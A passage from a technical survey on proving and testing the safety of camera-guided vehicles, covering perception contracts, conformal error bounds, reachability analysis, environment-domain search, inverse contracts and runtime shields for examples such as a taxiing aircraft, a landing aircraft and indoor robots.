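starting from state x at time t, if an opponent chooses the errors. The aircraft is provably safe wherever V is positive. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the run, when V equals l. At each earlier moment, it finds the errors that would reduce V fastest. For this aircraft's simple steering law, those are always the largest errors the bound allows, in one direction or the other, so the calculation is exact except for the spacing of its grid. It takes at most two seconds on a graphics card.

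Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and gradually widened the bound to cover more of them. An aircraft that starts on the centre line is provably safe for 20 seconds with a bound that covers 99.68% of the observed errors. With a bound that covers 99.7%, the proof fails, because some sequence of permitted errors takes the aircraft off the runway.

Engineers therefore cannot choose the coverage freely. A wider bound is more likely to hold but makes the system harder to prove safe, and the controller and the physics determine the widest bound that still allows a proof. The 99.68% figure is in effect the network's conformance rate for that bound.

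It is also a rate per picture. If the aircraft takes ten pictures a second, the union bound guarantees only a 36% chance that the error stays within the bound for all 200 pictures in a run.

A different controller can tolerate a wider bound. Lin and colleagues varied the two constants in the steering law and found combinations that are safe at 99.7%. Reacting too strongly to the estimated cross-track error makes the aircraft overcorrect when the estimate is wrong. Putting too much weight on the heading lets the aircraft drift sideways while its estimated heading looks correct.

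### Building the margin into the controller

In 2023, Yang, Pappas and colleagues, in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, had designed a controller around an estimated bound instead of checking an existing controller. They use a control barrier function, a function h that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller may use only actions that satisfy

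dh/dt ≥ −β(h),

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0. The closer the vehicle gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, and at the boundary h may not fall at all.

Because the controller has only an estimate of the state, Yang and colleagues tighten this condition so that it holds for every state within a distance Δ of the estimate. Among the actions that remain, the controller picks the one closest to what it would otherwise have done. It can keep that action for a time

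(Δ − b) / F,

where b is the conformal error bound and F is the fastest rate at which the state can change. With Δ = 1 m, b = 0.7 m and F = 3 m/s, the controller needs a new estimate after 0.1 seconds. If b rises to 0.97 m, it needs one after 0.01 seconds. A larger Δ allows more time but rules out more actions, and eventually no action may be left.

To find b, Yang and colleagues calibrate separately at each point of a grid of states, take the largest result and add an allowance for states between the points. The allowance depends on how quickly the sensor data and the estimate can change with the state. That rate may be very high for camera images. They tested the method on a simulated racing car with a laser scanner.

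They guarantee safety with probability 1 − ε between one estimate and the next, and (1 − ε)ᵐ over m intervals. The product assumes that errors in different intervals are independent, but when ε is small the union bound gives almost the same figure without that assumption. Either way, limiting the risk to 5% over 200 intervals again requires nearly 4,000 measurements, in this case at every grid point.

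### Running the whole vehicle instead

Engineers who have recorded thousands of drives for calibration could also estimate the failure rate directly by counting failures. If none of the 1,500 calibration drives in the hill task had failed, they could claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.2% of such drives fail. The proof with regional bounds allows up to 5% to fail. Counting also requires no model of the dynamics and no 256-hour verification.

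More calibration data cannot reverse this comparison. If the proof is correct, every drive that stays within the error bound is safe, so crashes can never outnumber violations of the bound. Counting crashes is therefore at least as good as counting violations when both use the same drives to support the same claim about future drives. The case for a contract must rest on some other advantage, and several of the usual arguments for contracts depend on how engineers collected the data.

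One argument is that engineers can reuse the error data when the controller changes. This works if they sampled each state separately, since a picture taken 1 m from the centre line does not depend on the steering law. Cleaveland and colleagues recorded their pictures at a constant 6 m/s and used them to analyse a car that starts at 20 m/s and brakes, so they had to assume that the detection rate depends on distance, not speed. Lin and colleagues also reused one set of images to test many steering laws.

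The argument fails with whole-drive calibration, because drives recorded under the old controller do not represent drives under a new one. Engineers have to record new drives, just as they would if they were counting crashes. They also have to do this when they replace the network, because different estimates lead to different actions.

Rarely visited states raise a similar problem. Uniform sampling covers the dangerous corners of the lane-keeping car's state space, but normal drives may contain almost no such states. Geng and colleagues merge any region that no drive has entered with the neighbouring region that has the smallest error bound. The overall 95% guarantee remains valid because new drives will rarely enter the region either. But the contract then contains a small error bound for states in which nobody has measured the error.

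Contracts help engineers locate faults even when they test with whole drives. A crash may be due to the network, the controller or the road surface. If the recorded errors stayed within a bound that the controller should tolerate, the engineers should look at the controller or the model of the vehicle. If the errors exceeded the bound, the engineers can find in the log where this first happened. They can also use violations to find problems in drives that ended safely. This makes the vehicle easier to improve, but it does not justify claiming a lower failure probability from the same set of drives.

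The proof also covers sequences of errors that never occurred in the test. Lin and colleagues simulated a rover among obstacles 10,000 times from each starting state, with random errors inside the bound. These runs missed many states from which a sequence of permitted errors leads to a collision. If real errors are as random as the simulated ones, such sequences may be too rare to matter. But a persistent error, such as one caused by poor light, may push the vehicle the same way at every step, which independent random errors almost never do.

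### Combining proofs with tests

A proof can reduce testing if engineers already have evidence about some of the components. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, simulated tests and stated assumptions into a single argument about a vehicle. Users write contracts for the components and describe the range of situations in Scenic, a language for generating random scenes. The proof checker Lean verifies the mathematical steps.

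Their first example is a car with automatic emergency braking that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera network. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The braking system uses the median of the three readings. If two readings are within 1 m of the true distance, so is the median, whatever the third is. When both guarantees apply, the distance is therefore accurate even if the camera network is completely wrong.

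Both guarantees apply in 35% of the scenes. ScenicProver counts those as successes without simulating them and uses the whole testing budget on the other 65%. It combines evidence about different components by adding their failure probabilities and multiplying their confidences. For example, it assumes with 99.9% confidence that the brakes may fail to slow the car as expected in 1% of cases. Combining this assumption with tests at 99.9% confidence gives 99.8% confidence in the whole argument.

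| Example | Scenes covered by proof | Safety bound from testing alone | Safety bound from proof and testing | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone flying along a wall | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

Each result used eight hours of simulation. For the drone, the upper bound on failure falls from 0.39% to 0.19%, about as expected when only 47% of the scenes need testing. Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the braking car by hand, which took a long time. The AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes, and Lean checked them the same way.

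The result for the braking car is harder to explain. The combined method reached a better bound in 15 minutes than testing alone did in eight hours, and saved simulation time cannot account for so large a difference. If the simulated sensors always met their guarantees, both methods would estimate the same failure rate, and the much longer test should give the tighter bound. Some failures may have occurred in scenes where the guarantees were supposed to prevent them. The combined method would miss those failures because it runs no simulations in those scenes, while testing alone would count them. Engineers could check this by running a small share of the simulations in scenes that the proof already covers.

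## Which environments an error bound covers

The safety figures that ScenicProver gives for the braking car hold only for the kinds of scene that its users described. Error bounds are limited in the same way, because a contract applies only to a specified range E of environments, and its conformance rate depends on how that range is sampled. If E contains only dry asphalt in daylight, the bound does not apply to snow. If E includes dusk but the testers seldom sample it, a bound with 95% coverage may fail in almost every dusk picture.

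### TaxiNet at different times and places

Simulated tests of the taxiing aircraft show how much the environment matters. Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test scenarios, runs them in a simulator and records violations of a requirement. They varied six parameters: the plane's distance from the centre line, its distance along the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. Boeing did not tell its partners at Berkeley which images it had used to train the network, so they could not target known gaps in the training data.

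Each test lasted 30 seconds. The plane could start up to 8 m from the centre line, so it had ten seconds to come within 1.5 m of the line and then had to stay there. It did so in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random tests and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated the failed tests with true values in place of the network's estimates, the plane passed, so the network had caused the failures.

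At 8 am the plane did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under dark cloud. The researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow appears in the image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon performance disappeared.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, searched for failures without simulating whole runs. They divided the aircraft's positions and headings into a grid of about a million states, rendered the camera image at each one and recorded the resulting steering command. They then used Hamilton-Jacobi analysis to work backwards from the edge of the runway and find every starting state from which these commands steer the plane off the runway. This took about 6.5 hours for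 one time of day. They estimate that simulating a run from every grid state would have taken 67.5 days.

In a comparison of morning and 9 pm, the safe starting positions differ. In the morning, if a plane starts about 110 m along the runway, right of the centre line, the network can mistake a painted side marking for the centre line and steer the plane off the runway. At night the marking is too dark to cause this error, and the plane taxis safely from the same state. Starting near the left edge, about 190 m along, is safe in the morning but not at night, when the network cannot detect the centre line.

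| Cause of failure | Where or when | What removes or reduces it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plane's shadow | Clear afternoons | Cloud, or shadows switched off | Fremont and colleagues |
| A crossing runway that hides the markings | About 1,450 m along | Extra training images | Fremont and colleagues |
| A side marking | Mornings, about 110 m along | Darkness, or a patch over the marking | Chakraborty and Bansal |
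| A poorly lit centre line | Nights, about 190 m along, near the left edge | Morning light | Chakraborty and Bansal |

Engineers therefore cannot measure an error bound in the worst-looking light and assume that it holds in better light. Random testing can also miss such failures, since Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random simulations to find the side-marking failure once. Their own method can miss failures between grid points, which are 22 cm apart across the runway and 1.5 m apart along it, and it must be rerun from scratch for every new time of day.

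Retraining changes the errors too. When Fremont and colleagues trained the network on the same number of images from their varied scenarios, the pass rate rose to 82% and performance became consistent throughout the day. The crossing runway remained a problem. A training set with more images from the crossing and the start of the runway raised the pass rate to 86%, but the plane did worse along the rest of the runway than with the evenly varied set. After any retraining, engineers have to re-estimate the error bound everywhere, including in places they were not trying to fix.

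### Searching for a domain in which the proof works

If a bound cannot cover every environment, engineers can look for a smaller set that it does cover. Suppose the one-variable car's network makes errors of up to 0.2 m in full light, and this limit grows by 0.2 m for every tenth of the light lost. The 1.2 m invariant tolerates errors of up to 1.2 m, so the proof holds down to half light. If the car must also never move farther from the line once it is more than 0.3 m away, the tolerable error is only 0.3 m and the proof holds only down to 95% of full light. The set of permissible environments depends on the requirement as well as the network.

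DaRePC, the algorithm behind the landing contracts described earlier, automates this search. It starts with a wide range of environments and a nominal environment in which the aircraft is known to land safely from at least one starting state. It fits a contract to sampled images and computes all the states the aircraft could reach if every estimate stayed within that contract. It then compares those states with the requirement, a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

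- If the reachable states always lie inside the boxes, the algorithm returns the contract and the range of environments.
- If at some moment they lie entirely outside, it returns the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
- If they lie partly outside, it splits the set of starting states, removes the environments with the largest perception errors, fits a new contract and repeats the check.

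For the landing aircraft, the environment has two parameters, the ambient light level and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds, DaRePC had removed most conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, where 1 is the nominal level. It had also removed some conditions close to the nominal level, with the sun at 14° to 23° to the runway, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the points it uses to estimate the aircraft's position. At the same sun angles, the network worked reliably with ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6, because the sun compensated for the dim ambient light. An engineer who tested each parameter separately would probably have missed both effects.

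The developers simulated 30 landings in the remaining conditions, and all met the requirement. Of ten landings in the removed conditions, eight violated it. The other two met it, which shows that a condition's removal means only that the proof failed there. The 30 successes are limited evidence because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

The proof assumes that every estimate lies within the contract, but the developers asked for a conformance rate of only 90%. The rate was 92.4% on about 40,000 samples and 98.6% on the 30 simulated landings. The higher rate still means about 14 estimates outside the contract per landing. On one landing, the aircraft left the computed set of reachable states but stayed inside the boxes.

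DaRePC found a counterexample when the aircraft could start between 100 m and 140 m above the ground, instead of between 118 m and 122 m. All 30 simulations from the states and lighting conditions it returned violated the requirement.

The second case is a drone that flies through a series of gates in a laboratory, with fog and ambient light as the environment parameters. Its perception module combines the current image with earlier ones, so its error at a given position depends on how the drone got there. The developers therefore sampled images along the planned route. They required a conformance rate of only 70% because the module is highly sensitive. After 23 rounds, the remaining environments formed a small region around clear air and full light. All 20 test flights inside this region succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside it failed.

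DaRePC provably ends with either a contract or a counterexample under certain conditions. The contract must conform, and it must converge to the network's actual estimates as the range of environments shrinks to the nominal one. The system must also meet or violate its requirement with some margin, because in a borderline case the algorithm could keep splitting forever. The theorem does not guarantee a domain of any particular size, so the algorithm could succeed with a domain that contains almost nothing but the nominal light.

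### Contracts that require convergence

In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) apply the same kind of search to stability, which here means that the aircraft converges to its planned path rather than merely staying inside a region. An operating design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to be used.

The standard tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. If V always falls outside a target region, the system must end up in that region. A Lyapunov perception contract keeps the conformance condition and replaces invariant preservation with

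∇V(x) · f(x, z) ≤ −W(x), for all x and all z in M(x).

The left-hand side is the rate at which V changes when the controller acts on the estimate z, and f now gives the rate of change of the state. W is positive outside the target region and zero inside it. The relaxed requirement for the one-variable car is similar. It allowed free movement only within 0.3 m of the line, but it was slightly weaker because a car outside that band could stay at the same distance from the line.

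For the landing aircraft, V is half the squared distance from the planned path plus a term for the error in orientation. The target region is V ≤ 6.48, which keeps the aircraft within 3.6 m of the path. The network estimates only the position, because gyroscopes measure the orientation directly.

The algorithm, DaReLPC, fits a contract as DaRePC does. It then divides the states into small cells and uses CROWN, a tool that bounds the outputs of complicated functions, to compute an upper limit on the rate of change of V in each cell. If V might not decrease in some cell outside the target, the algorithm shrinks the range of environments towards the nominal one and fits a new contract.

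Li and colleagues ran the algorithm on two sets of images. The first came from the Gazebo simulator, with the same ranges of ambient light and sun angle as before. The second came from Google Earth and showed Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with ambient light between 0.6 and 1 and snow between 0 and 0.4. In both cases the algorithm found a contract and a domain in which it could show that the system was stable. They describe the domains as non-convex, which means that a lighting condition halfway between two acceptable ones can be unacceptable, so a simple rule such as "ambient light above 0.6" cannot describe these domains.

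They prove that DaReLPC returns only Lyapunov perception contracts, and that it will find one if the system is stable in the nominal environment. The first claim is stronger than the sampling supports. By definition, such a contract contains every estimate in the domain, but the samples can only show that the conformance rate probably exceeds a chosen target. Even this conclusion is slightly optimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a contract fixed before the samples are counted, and both algorithms use the same samples to fit the radius and to count conformance. With tens of thousands of samples the difference is probably small, and counting on a separate test set would avoid the problem.

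Convergence also guarantees little about timing. Li and colleagues require V to fall at a rate of at least 0.001 outside the target. An aircraft that starts 4 m from the path with the right orientation has V = 8, so if the rate is per second, the condition alone guarantees only that it reaches the target region within about 25 minutes, while the descent takes less than four minutes. The real aircraft presumably converges much faster, but guaranteeing a safe touchdown also requires either a bound on convergence time or a constraint on position, like DaRePC's boxes.

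### When the controller leads to new states

Even after engineers have a domain and a bound, there may be distribution shift, meaning that the conditions in use differ from those in the data. One form can occur when the vehicle goes to places that the data did not include, even if the world has not changed.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, give an example in which calibration itself causes the shift. A four-legged robot crosses a room full of chairs. A pre-trained network draws boxes around the chairs, and a planner chooses a path between the boxes. Suppose engineers record some runs, find that the boxes are often too small and enlarge them. The robot now makes wider detours and views the chairs from angles that the recorded runs lacked, so the error bound from those runs no longer has its guarantee. (The whole-drive bounds in the previous section avoid this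 particular problem because engineers use them only in the proof, and the controller never acts on them.)

The solution is to treat a room as one sample and to score it by its worst error. For each calibration room i, Dixit and colleagues compute

Uᵢ = the smallest q for which boxes enlarged by q on every side contain all visible chairs, from every robot position.

Conformal prediction then turns the scores into an error bound for a new room. The bound does not depend on the robot's route, because the score covers every position from which the robot might look. In practice, these positions are 2,000 fixed points, which the planner also uses to build its paths.

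The calibration used 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m square with one to five chairs, and allowed a miss in 15% of rooms. This required expanding the boxes around the chairs by 0.75 m on every side. Averaging over positions as well as rooms reduced the margin to 0.05 m. The larger margin can leave a robot very little room to move, since it shrinks a 1.8 m gap to about 0.4 m. To recover some space, the robot treats an area as occupied only if its boxes have covered that area in every view so far. This is safe as long as the boxes contain the chairs in each view.

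To create a shift, they changed the planner to put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance.

| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Runs with a missed obstacle | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position in each room | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position in each room | 10 | 2% | 0% |

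The worst-position method stayed far below the permitted 15% with both planners. But most of its advantage may have little to do with distribution shift. A bound that fails in 15% of single views has about an 80% chance of failing at least once in ten independent views, even if the robot visits exactly the positions in the data. The planner's effect is the difference between the first two rows. If each row covers 100 rooms, as in the main simulations, chance could explain the rise in misses from 54% to 64%, but it is unlikely to explain the fall in collisions.

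They also tested the robot in a real room with 30 different arrangements of chairs, using a bound of 0.73 m from the simulator. The robot was safe in 90% of them. With the averaged bound, it missed an obstacle in every arrangement and hit a chair in half of them. The 90% result is consistent with the guaranteed 85%, although 30 trials are also consistent with a true rate as low as 76%. Strictly, the guarantee did not apply to these arrangements, because they contained four to eight chairs instead of one to five and so did not come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms.

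The guarantee also assumes that the obstacles stand still and that the robot knows its own position.

Some datasets contain many images but few environments. The finest lane-keeping grid has at least 48,000 test images, but they show only six combinations of road and light. Even if those six were drawn at random from all the environments the car will meet, conformal prediction could give a finite error bound only for a miss rate of at least one in seven, and more images of the same six would not lower that minimum.

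The number of rooms also limits how much data engineers can use to improve the network. With 200 rooms for further training and 200 for calibration, the margin fell to 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of test rooms. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in 76%.

### When the world changes

Calibrating over all positions does not help if the robot moves from a furniture showroom to a warehouse, because the new rooms are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* proposes measuring how well an old model fits the new conditions and attaching that measurement to the guarantee.

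The method begins with an interval model like the one for the braking car, and a model checker computes the lowest probability of success that the model's probability ranges allow. Engineers then collect true states and estimates in the new environment. For each state, they use Bayesian statistics to calculate how likely it is, given the new data, that the true probabilities lie within the old ranges. The resulting statement has the form "with confidence 1 − γ, the vehicle succeeds in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β". The new data affect γ but not β.

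Suppose that, in the old model, the network makes a certain error in 10% to 20% of pictures taken in one state. If it makes the error in 15 of 100 new pictures, the confidence for that state is about 84%, assuming that all rates were equally plausible beforehand. With 30 errors, the confidence is below 1%. With only 5, it is about 5%, even though the network is performing better. Low confidence therefore indicates a different environment, but not necessarily a more dangerous one.

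In the first experiment, a simulated agent moves towards a point whose position it can measure only roughly. The confidence was between 65% and 78% in four datasets from the original environment. It was zero in ten environments where the researchers had added a constant error to the measurements, which cut the success rate from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The two groups are cleanly separated, but the researchers left out environments with smaller errors because they could not clearly label them as familiar or shifted, although engineers would most need the method in those cases.

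The second experiment adds noise to the images in the hill-climbing task. The model checker computed a success probability of 99.91% from two starting states, both already well up the final slope and moving towards the top at or near full speed.

The reported confidence is also weaker than the theorem requires. For the safety probability to hold in the new environment, the new probabilities have to lie within the old ranges in all states at once. The researchers report the median confidence over states, because the lowest value is often very low for lack of data. If ten states each had a confidence of 75% and were independent, the confidence in all ten would be less than 6%, and the first experiment has 576 states. More data from the new environment would raise the confidence in states where the new probabilities do lie within the ranges.

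Someone also has to measure the vehicle's true position in the new environment. Engineers could use those measurements to build a new model for that environment and verify it directly. Checking the old model instead avoids a second verification, which matters if verification is slow, but it still requires collecting the measurements.

### Conditions that nobody listed

Fremont and colleagues did not list the plane's shadow or the crossing runway among their parameters. Their tests exposed both because they depend on parameters that were listed. Time and cloud determine whether the shadow is visible, and the distance along the runway determines whether the crossing is in view. The team also dropped an original parameter for tyre marks on the runway because its effect turned out to be negligible. The engineers were thus poor at guessing what would confuse the network, but searching over broad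 parameters partly made up for this.

A search cannot find the effect of a condition that it holds constant. Chakraborty and Bansal used one runway at one airport, so their results do not cover a runway with different markings. In DaRePC's landing domain, only two properties of the light vary. If fresh rubber on the touchdown zone hid the points that the network detects, splitting and shrinking would not reveal the problem.

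Sampling whole environments, as Dixit and colleagues do with rooms, does not require a list of conditions. If engineers drew 400 real rooms at random from the buildings where the robot will work, the bound would cover dirty windows, mirrors and anything else that occurs there, whether or not anyone had thought of it. But it would cover each condition only in proportion to how often it occurs. A condition found in one room out of a thousand would probably be missing from the sample, and the failures the bound permits could include every such room. A parameter search can test a rare low sun as thoroughly as an ordinary noon sun. Each approach can cover conditions the other misses, so a test programme could use both.

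### From simulated to real images

Most of these environments exist only in a simulator, which can place the camera anywhere and change the light in ways that would be impossible at an airport. For the drone, the developers built a simulator from photographs of the real laboratory, using a neural network to render the scene from new angles. The simulator runs the same perception code as the real drone. The Google Earth images show the surroundings of real airports, but the changes in light and snow are adjustments to existing imagery, so the images do not show how wet snow reflects a runway's lights.

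The robot's tests with 30 chair arrangements in one real room are the only direct evidence here on whether an error bound from a simulator holds outside it. The sensor may have made the transfer easier, because the robot's network uses point clouds (sets of measured positions in space), which depend much less on colour and lighting than the images a runway network receives. Dixit and colleagues also built their simulated rooms from detailed models of real furniture so that the network would perform the same in simulated and real rooms.

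A domain found in a simulator is also expressed in the simulator's units. An ambient light level of 0.6 in Gazebo does not correspond to a known light meter reading at Heathrow, and a snow level of 0.4 is not a depth in centimetres. Before a pilot could use such a domain to decide whether to land automatically, someone would have to photograph the runway in measured conditions and match the photographs to simulated images. Software that flags unfamiliar images during the approach could catch some conditions outside the domain without this matching, but a familiar-looking image can still mislead the network, as happened with the side marking on an ordinary morning.

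## Using a contract when the true position is unknown

A vehicle in service has only the network's estimates of its position, so it cannot directly check whether their errors stay within the contract's bounds. It can still make some use of the contract because it has a record of earlier estimates, its own steering commands and data on the network's errors in tests.

### Sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe

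The weakest assumption describes all the perception behaviour that a given controller can tolerate. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* computes it for TaxiNet from models of the controller and the aircraft, without images. A perception module satisfies the assumption exactly when the modelled aircraft stays safe with that module.

The smallest model has three positions (left, centre, right) and three headings (left, straight, right), which gives nine possible estimates. The plane starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The algorithm has five steps:

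1. Join the models of the controller and the aircraft, allow any estimate at every step, and mark leaving the taxiway or over-turning as an error. Hide whatever the finished monitor will be unable to observe.
2. Work backwards from the errors. If the aircraft can get from some situation to an error without a further estimate, no perception module can prevent it, so that situation counts as an error too.
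3. Group all the situations that the system could be in after the same observed sequence. If one of them is an error, the whole group counts as an error.
4. Place no restriction on sequences that the system can never produce.
5. Delete the errors. The remaining sequences form the assumption.

If the monitor can observe both true positions and estimates, the result resembles a perception contract. For example, a plane that is right of the line and points right has to turn left. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn it left, of which one is correct and two are wrong but harmless.

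The researchers also computed a monitor for use in service that needs only the estimates. For three positions, it has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft together. For 101 positions, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709, and computing it takes 82 seconds on a laptop.

Leaving out the true positions can make the monitor stricter but never more permissive, because it has to reject a sequence of estimates if any true course of events that fits the sequence ends in an error. In the taxiing model, the monitor becomes no stricter. The estimates determine the steering commands, and the commands determine the plane's true position because the start is fixed and the modelled plane always responds in the same way. A plane that really moved like this could therefore navigate without a camera. The seven monitor states correspond to the seven situations in which the plane can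 still avoid an error.

The restriction is more limiting when the car moves unpredictably. If the one-variable car starts on the line, a monitor can calculate the true offset by adding up the car's corrections. But if the car can also slip sideways by up to 5 cm per step, its position after 25 steps is uncertain by 1.25 m in either direction, and no sequence of estimates can guarantee that it is still within 1.2 m of the line. A monitor that works from estimates alone has to stop the car before then. A contract that compares estimates with true values has no such time limit and only has to be slightly stricter to allow for the slipping.

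The researchers treat an alarm as the end of the run. Using TaxiNet's measured error frequencies, they found that the probability of an alarm approaches 1 as runs get longer, though much more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. The frequencies in their appendix imply a probability of 7.7% by the second estimate and 49% by the tenth, with the average run ending at about the 15th. In this model, each alarm comes immediately before a step that would take the plane off the taxiway or past its heading limit, so none of them are false alarms.

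The safety proof covers every error that TaxiNet could make, including errors that appear in none of the images, because the images affect only the estimated alarm rate. The proof does depend on the model of the aircraft, so a gust of wind or a different starting position could make the monitor accept an unsafe sequence. The plane also needs a safe way to stop, which it would have to use often with this network.

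### From an estimate back to the possible states

An inverse contract works from a single estimate. For a contract M and an estimate z, it gives the set of states in which the contract allows z:

M⁻¹(z) = {x : z ∈ M(x)}.

If the network conforms to M, this set always contains the true state. Suppose the vehicle is in state x and the network outputs z. By conformance, z is in M(x), so by definition x is in M⁻¹(z).

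Suppose the one-variable car's network is never wrong by more than 0.3 m. An estimate of 1 m then means that the car is at least 0.7 m left of the line and at most 1.2 m, where the invariant ends. Under the much looser contract that the controller can tolerate, an estimate of −0.5 m is compatible with every position from 1.2 m right of the line to 1.1 m left of it, which is nearly the whole invariant. A contract therefore helps to locate the car only if its bounds are close to the network's actual errors.

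In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned the inverse directly from data. Their quadcopter uses a camera to find a landing pad and must switch off its motors inside a box measuring 10 × 10 × 5 cm. A small neural network takes the quadcopter's state and the estimated position of the pad, and outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. They trained the network on 5,000 measurements and penalised ellipsoids that missed the true position. They also penalised large volumes, because the network could otherwise avoid misses by outputting an ellipsoid the size of the room.

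If the ellipsoid fits inside the target box, the quadcopter flies to its centre and lands. Otherwise, it flies to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measures again. It landed correctly in all ten trials, but failed in nine of ten when it used a tiny fixed ellipsoid around each estimate, which amounts to trusting the camera.

Sun and colleagues prove an upper bound on the miss rate, but it is probably too loose to be useful here. One of its terms grows with √(p/N), where p is the number of network parameters and N the number of training samples. The network has about 10,900 parameters, so this square root is about 1.5, and the term also contains a factor of 12. Better evidence comes from a separate flight test, in which the ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19% of measurements. That rate is an average over all measurements, but the quadcopter lands only after a measurement with a small ellipsoid.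 If one measurement in ten has a small enough ellipsoid and all the misses occur in those measurements, 1.9% of landings would rely on a wrong ellipsoid.

The same test included an error absent from the training data. Most of the perception error came from poor synchronisation between the camera and the positioning system, so the researchers increased the camera's lag by enlarging its image buffer. As the buffer grew from one image to five, the miss rate rose from 0.19% to 11.05%. The ellipsoid network has no input that measures the lag, so it could not directly allow for the change.

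An ellipsoid is also a poor shape when an obstacle could be in either of two separate places. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (Du, Kim and Lyu, 2026) uses a union of several ellipsoids instead, so that a robot can pass between them. Its guarantee limits the average miss rate over new trials drawn in the same way as the training trials. But the derivation assumes that the training loss is never smaller than the miss rate, which is not always true. With one ellipsoid at full weight, a point just outside it counts as one miss but adds only about 0.69 to the loss.

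### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A vehicle that has only a set of possible states still has to choose an action. Miao and colleagues have the controller act as if the vehicle were in the riskiest state that lies in both the set and the invariant. If the car ahead could be 15 m to 25 m away, the controller brakes as if it were 15 m away.

Their theorem requires a measure of risk under which any action that preserves the invariant in one state also preserves it in every less risky state. The proof starts from conformance, which guarantees that the set contains the true state. The chosen state is therefore at least as risky as the true one. The controller is safe when it receives true values, so its action would preserve the invariant in the chosen state. By the requirement on the risk measure, the same action also preserves the invariant in the true state.

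Distance to the car ahead plausibly has this property, because braking hard enough for a near car is also enough for a distant one, but sideways position does not. If the one-variable car could be 1.2 m left of the line or 1.1 m right of it, the left position is riskier, so the controller moves the car 24 cm to the right. If the car is actually on the right, it ends up 1.34 m from the line, outside the invariant. The theorem therefore does not cover a set of possible positions that extends far to both sides of the line.

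The tests used a simulated cruise-control system that keeps the car in its lane with LaneNet and detects the car ahead with YOLO. The researchers combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe when the system used true values, but only the nine in clear weather were safe when it used the networks' estimates. The correction kept those nine safe and made another 33 safe in fog and rain. Those 33 runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with true values, so the car was not simply stopping whenever the estimates were uncertain.

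| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The conformance violations that Miao and colleagues found in the logs probably only partly explain the 12 remaining failures. Their inverse contract is a Bayesian neural network that outputs a range of possible states, and this range contained the true state in 91.2% of test samples. If misses were independent, only about 1% of 50-step runs would have none, so many of the successful runs probably contained misses too. The table also shows that the steering controller made a large difference on the same roads and in the same weather.

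The theorem does not protect against errors of a kind that the learned inverse contract does not cover. Acting on the worst state in the set is cautious only if the set contains the true state. If the car ahead is 15 m away but the set of possible distances runs from 35 m to 45 m, the controller brakes as if the car were 35 m away.

### Shields that use earlier estimates

A shield is a program that blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) start with a shield that would work if the taxiing plane's true position were known. They then use conformal prediction to turn each image into a set of possible positions, and allow only actions that are safe at all of them. They prove a bound on the probability of failure over a whole run, but only for perfect perception. With a real network, the sets may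 contain the true position less often than conformal prediction guarantees, because the shield changes where the plane goes.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this problem by measuring error frequencies separately for each true state. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model in which the controller cannot observe the state directly.) Their shield also remembers earlier estimates. It maintains a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and updates it in two stages. The model of the vehicle's movement first gives a predicted probability p(x) for each state x. When the estimate z arrives, the new probability is

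b(x) = α(z | x) p(x) / Σ α(z | x′) p(x′),

where α(z | x) is again the probability of estimate z in state x, and the sum runs over all states x′.

The shield uses a confidence interval for each value of α and keeps track of a range of beliefs. Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states, which could stand for a plane left or right of the line. Suppose the probability of "left" is between 0.4 and 0.6 before the network outputs "left". It gives this output in 70% to 90% of images when the plane is on the left, and in 20% to 40% when it is on the right. The lowest new probability of "left" is

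0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. The shield allows an action only if its lowest probability of being safe is at least β. An action that is safe only on the left is therefore permissible for β = 0.5 but not for β = 0.6.

The theorem says that, with confidence λ in the test data, the vehicle stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ,

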